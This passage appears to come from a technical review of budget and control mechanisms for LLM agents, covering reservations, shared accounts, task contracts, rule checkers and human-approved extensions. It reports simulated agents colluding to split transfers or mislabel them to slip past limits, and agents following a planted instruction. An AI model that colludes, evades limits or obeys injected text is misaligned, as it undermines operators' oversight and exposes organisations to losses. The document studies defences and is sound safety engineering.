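| Split the budget equally in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 runs were almost identical because the model's settings allowed very little randomness, so they show that the fault can occur but not how often it would occur in practice. The same faulty code would have passed every run with a limit of 69 units or more, so a developer who tests with a generous limit could easily miss the fault.

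A lock makes the other sub-agents wait while one of them checks the balance and makes its reservation. After the first reservation only 29 units were left, so the software refused the other two calls. Queuing them would have been better, because once the first call settled at 23 units, 37 would have been free, enough for the second call but not for the third.

Khan's program guards against a developer forgetting the lock. The program is written in Rust, a programming language that can forbid copying a value. If the code lets two sub-agents use the same budget, it does not compile and cannot run.

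Zhang's *Agent libOS* also distinguishes a check from a reservation. A check can reject an action that is obviously too large, but it doesn't set aside any of the allowance, so two actions can both pass even if together they exceed the limit. The software saves a reservation to permanent storage before the action starts, so the reservation survives a crash. Usage counts against the sub-agent and every agent above it. If the action definitely never started, the software releases the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, the full reservation counts as used, as under the strict rule for missing records.

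### The price of caution

The highest possible cost of a call is usually far above the actual cost. By default, Khan's program estimates the cost from the length of the request and the maximum length of the answer, then adds a safety margin. It typically reserves four to six times the call's actual cost.

| Way of estimating | Reservation compared with actual cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| From length, with a fixed margin | 6.2 times on average, median 2.5 | ties up the most money |
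| From length, with a margin that adapts to past calls | median 2.1 | still reserves about double |
| Counting the request's tokens exactly | 1.0 to 1.1 times | adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call |

When an agent makes its calls one at a time, refunds keep the loss small. In one of Khan's trials, an agent had 40 tasks and a limit of five cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the program refused the other 18. A task cost about 0.18 cents on average but needed a reservation of about one cent, so the refusals began when slightly less than a cent was left. Ten agents working in parallel would have needed about ten cents of free budget to do less than two cents' worth of work.

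Some models built for step-by-step reasoning have no dependable worst case, because they can produce hidden text that the provider charges for but that the limit on answer length does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning controls as the main limit and reservations as a second safeguard.

### Fifty agents that each obey their own limits

A lock protects an account that agents already share. If each agent has its own limit and there is no shared account, the agents can together cause far too much harm even though each check is correct. Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, described earlier, measures this effect.

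In the simulation, each of fifty agents buys for one product line. A purchase may cost at most $50,000, and there is a limit on how often each agent may buy. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day of 1,000 time steps. Normally, each agent has a one in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase at each step. A supplier's price alert makes buying attractive to all of them and raises that chance to one in 20 for 50 steps. On average, the agents make about 125 proposals during the alert and about 24 during the rest of the day.

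In all 300 runs where the agents had only their own limits to obey, the loss exceeded the amount the company tolerated. The table shows the average loss as a multiple of that amount.

| Number of agents | Own limits only | With a shared account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

Without the shared account, losses grow in proportion to the number of agents because total demand grows. The tolerated loss stays fixed, so the shared account keeps losses constant by rejecting more purchases as the number of agents grows. With 1,000 agents, it permits only about 1% of the losses they would otherwise have caused, so it must reject nearly all of their purchases.

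Before each purchase, software outside the agent works out the charge and checks it against the balances of the agent, its team and the whole company. If the charge fits within all three, the software reserves it in all three in a single step that no other purchase can interrupt. Otherwise it refuses the purchase.

The shared account also limits agents that work together to get around the rules. In one test, the agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. Their individual limits allowed the full amount, while the shared account allowed only $459,000, however small the pieces were. Capping each agent's share of the account at 5% reduced the total to $200,000.

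#### Why a circuit breaker is too slow

A circuit breaker is a simpler safeguard that stops every agent once the observed losses reach the limit. With immediate loss data, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerated amount. With data delayed by 50 steps, they reached 2.2 times that amount, only slightly below the 2.4 times reached without a breaker. The price alert also lasted 50 steps, so most of the purchases were complete before the breaker triggered.

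#### Refused work

Ordinary purchases use about 85% of the account on a typical day, which leaves little room for a sudden rush. A budget equal to the tolerated loss covered all ordinary purchases before the alert but only 14% of the purchases during it. Afterwards, even ordinary purchases had to wait for the next day's budget. Halving the budget still covered 93% of ordinary purchases. Doubling the original budget covered more of the rush, but losses exceeded the tolerated amount in a third of the runs.

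A limit for each team keeps one team from using up everyone's budget. In a test with one misbehaving team, another team could complete only 48% of its work when the two shared an account. Capping each team at 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%.

#### Wrong prices

Wrong charges can push real losses over the limit, as mentioned earlier. Mohammadi's tests show how often this happens:

| Error | Result |
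|---|---|
| Charges half as high as they should be | losses over the limit in 32% of runs |
| Charges four times too high | only 5% of the proposed value goes through |
| Colluding agents label final transfers as refundable | over the limit in 77% of runs |
| During the alert, the recoverable share of each purchase drops from 75% to 25% | over the limit in 59% of runs |

Setting charges too high is safer than setting them too low, because people complain about refused purchases, but nothing in the account shows when charges are too low. In the last case, raising the charges during the alert helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the change.

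A single cause could realistically affect many agents at once. Mohammadi examined published test runs in which agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action.

### Writing the limits into a task

Software can reserve against a budget only if each task states its limits in a form that a program can read. Ye and Tan propose a contract with seven parts: what the agent receives, what it has to deliver, which tools it may use, how much of each resource it may consume, how long it may take, what counts as success, and what ends the task early. A contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or canceled.

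An agent with a contract can write contracts for its sub-agents. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises before dividing up the rest. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget goes back into a common pool.

The contract needs fixing because it allows usage up to and including the budget but also counts usage equal to the budget as a violation. For example, an agent that makes exactly 50 calls on a budget of 50 would violate the contract even though it stayed within the limit.

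The software shows the agent how much of its budget is left and halts it if it goes over. Because the software counts tokens after each action, it cannot prevent the agent from exceeding a token limit. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. Limits on duration are harder to enforce than Ye and Tan suggest. They consider these limits fully enforceable because the software can check the clock before each action, but an action that begins one second before the deadline may run for an hour. The software also needs an upper bound on how long the action can take, or a way to cut it off.

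In Ye and Tan's main test, agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems, with and without a contract.

| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |
| Most rounds allowed | 3 | 6 |

The difference in problems solved could be due to chance. The 90% reduction in tokens is real, but it is weak evidence for the effect of the token budget itself. That budget was 50,000, over 14 times the average use, so most of the reduction may have come from the lower number of rounds and the reminders about the budget. Token use without a contract also varied enormously, which suggests that the average was raised by a few very long runs, which a limit is mainly meant to prevent.

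### Rules about order cannot add up usage

Other enforcement software checks the order of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Agent-C. Before an agent uses a tool, for example to look up an order or issue a refund, Agent-C adds the proposed step to the trace of its actions so far and checks whether the trace can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, the model has to propose a different step. On simulated customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks.

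Agent-C's rules have five basic forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Before | the agent confirms who the customer is before it opens an order |
| After | the agent closes a file after opening it |
| Seq | the agent uses a resource and later disposes of it |
| Forall | the agent never deletes the main folder |
| Exists | the agent creates a certain record at some point |

The language cannot express a budget. It includes addition and multiplication, but each basic form refers to at most two steps of the trace, and nothing in the language adds up a value over all steps. For example, a rule can limit the combined cost of any two purchases to 20 dollars, but three purchases of nine dollars each would satisfy it and cost 27 dollars in total.

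Counting fails for the same reason. Combinations of the basic rules can express "at most one refund", because it means that no refund follows another, but they can't express "at most two refunds". If all refunds are identical, every basic rule has the same truth value for a trace of two refunds as for a trace of three, so no combination can allow two refunds and forbid three.

Agent-C can get around this because its rules can also read values that a tool stores. If the payment tool keeps a running total, a rule can require that the total plus the price of the next purchase is at most 20 dollars, and Agent-C enforces this before the purchase happens. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the stored values. If several agents share the total, they can all read it before any of them has paid, as in Khan's test. To prevent this, the payment tool would also have to reserve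 the money.

### A threshold for each action

Reservations keep an agent within its budget but don't stop it from using everything at the start. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the budget over the whole run. At each step, the method divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and multiplies the result by a factor g:

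$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{remaining steps}} \times g$$

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when conditions look dangerous, for example in dense traffic. If an action's estimated cost is above the threshold, the agent takes a safer fallback action instead. With a budget of 10 units for 100 steps and g equal to 1, the first threshold is 0.1 units. If the agent uses only 2 units in the first 50 steps, the threshold rises to 8/50, or 0.16 units.

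As long as every action obeys the threshold, the first part of the formula can only stay level or rise, because an action that uses no more than its share of the budget leaves at least the same share for each later step. It falls only when an action uses more than the threshold allowed, either because the estimate was wrong or because the fallback used too much. This contradicts Tomashevskiy's description of the threshold as getting stricter as the budget runs down.

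The method works well when a step can use a small part of the budget, such as by getting slightly too close to another car, but poorly when each step counts as either 0 or 1. With a budget of 5 risky steps in a run of 10, the first threshold is 0.5, so the method blocks any risky step. It starts to permit them only halfway through the run, when the remaining budget equals the number of remaining steps, even if a risky step would have been most useful at the start.

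In four simulated driving tasks, the method reduced the average collision rate to 0.7%, from 8.2% for the same driving policy without any protection. That comparison does not show that a threshold based on a budget works better than a fixed one. The spread of the results is also uncertain, because the appendix lists almost the same standard deviations for collision rates as for distances between vehicles.

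The guarantee that no action exceeds its threshold depends on the agent always having a fallback that stays within the threshold. For example, a car halfway through a busy intersection may not have one.

### What to do when the budget runs out

The same difficulty arises whenever enforcement software refuses an agent's next action, because doing nothing can also do harm. The robot holding a load over someone's head was one example. Another is an agent that has canceled a customer's old contract but hasn't started the new one. One developer quoted in Khan's catalogue said of agents that reach their limit on rounds, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." Ye and Tan's software simply halts the agent.

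Part of the budget therefore has to be kept for a safe stop. Let U be the usage so far, R the reservations for other actions in progress, and w the most the next action can use. Let s be the most that could then be needed to reach a safe state. The software should allow the action only if

$$U + R + w + s \le B$$

This applies the idea behind Castellano and colleagues' smallest safe budget, described in the section on training. The value of s depends on what the agent is doing, so it may be zero while the agent reads documentation and large while the agent changes a database.

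Suppose an agent has 1,000 calls to move 1,200 customer records to a new database, at one call per record. Moving a record back also takes one call. Without a reserve, the agent moves 1,000 records and halts, leaving the customers split between two databases. If it reserves enough calls to undo its work, it has to stop after 500 records and use the other 500 calls to move them back, so it achieves nothing. The software could have calculated beforehand that the job would exceed the limit and refused to start it.

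It would be better to divide the job into batches of 50 records that each leave both databases in working order. The agent then needs 50 calls left before it starts a batch, and it can move 1,000 records and stop cleanly. The remaining 200 can wait for a new budget.

When a limit applies to time without oversight, the time the agent takes to stop counts toward it. If a warehouse robot needs up to 40 seconds to put down its load and back away from people, it has to begin the stop no later than 5 minutes and 20 seconds in to stay within a six-minute limit.

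The agent should not be able to spend the reserve on its task. A short, fixed program can carry out the stop, using only the actions it needs. If the reserve runs out during the stop, the program should normally finish anyway and report the overshoot as a breach. Freezing the robot with its load in the air to save ten seconds would defeat the purpose of the limit.

Rules about order can conflict with a budget when the agent has to stop. If an Agent-C rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, an agent that runs out of calls with a file open must either break the rule or exceed the budget. The reserve should therefore cover every step that the rules still require. Agent-C records an error if a run ends with such a step outstanding, but it doesn't reserve any of the budget for that step.

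After a safe stop, an agent limited by a sliding window or a token bucket can resume once old usage drops out of the window or the bucket refills. If the limit is a total for the session, waiting does not help, and the job ends unless somebody grants an extension.

### Granting an extension

Neither the agent nor the software that enforces its budget should be able to extend that budget. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose a controller that predicts when an agent will cross a limit and acts before that happens. The controller may tighten limits but never loosen them, and it may shut the agent down as a last resort. They have not yet tested the design quantitatively, but the restriction is still sensible because an agent cannot get looser limits by misleading the controller. A person then has to grant any extension.

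Mohammadi recommends leaving the original budget unchanged and recording each extension as a separate, approved amount. If an operator adds three minutes to a six-minute limit, a separate entry in the log lets later readers see that the session needed more time than the limit's author intended. Raising the limit to nine minutes would hide this, because the log would show only a session that stayed within its limit.

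The number of extensions also needs a limit, or approval becomes a routine way around the budget. In the purchasing simulation, an authority that could approve 50 exceptions a day restored 93% of the purchases after the price alert and added $75,000 of possible losses. The simulation does not count approved losses as a breach, but they are still real losses, so whoever agreed to tolerate a loss of $250,000 should know about them.

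Zhang's rules for releasing sensitive data are a good model for the approval. Each approval applies to one exact operation, works once, has a deadline, and cannot be passed to another agent. The system also separates records from permissions, so a log entry of an earlier approval never authorizes the next action.

For an agent that has stopped near its six-minute limit, the record of an extension might look like this:

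| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Usage when the agent stopped | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| Extra time granted | 3 minutes, for this session only |
| Purpose | finish the current batch of records |
| Permissions during the extra time | no write access outside the new database |
| Added chance of harm | 0.05%, at one harm per 100 unprotected hours |
| Approved by, and when | name of the operator, date and time |
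| Expires | at the end of the session |
| Used | the enforcement software fills this in afterwards |

The usage figures should come from the enforcement software, because the agent has an interest in the outcome and, as the timekeeping tests showed, may not know how long it has been running. The person approving the request needs enough time to read it. If requests arrive faster than people can read them, the agent should stay stopped until someone has read its request. When most sessions need an extension, the operator should review the tolerated risk, then either set a new budget or reorganize the work so that it needs less time without oversight.
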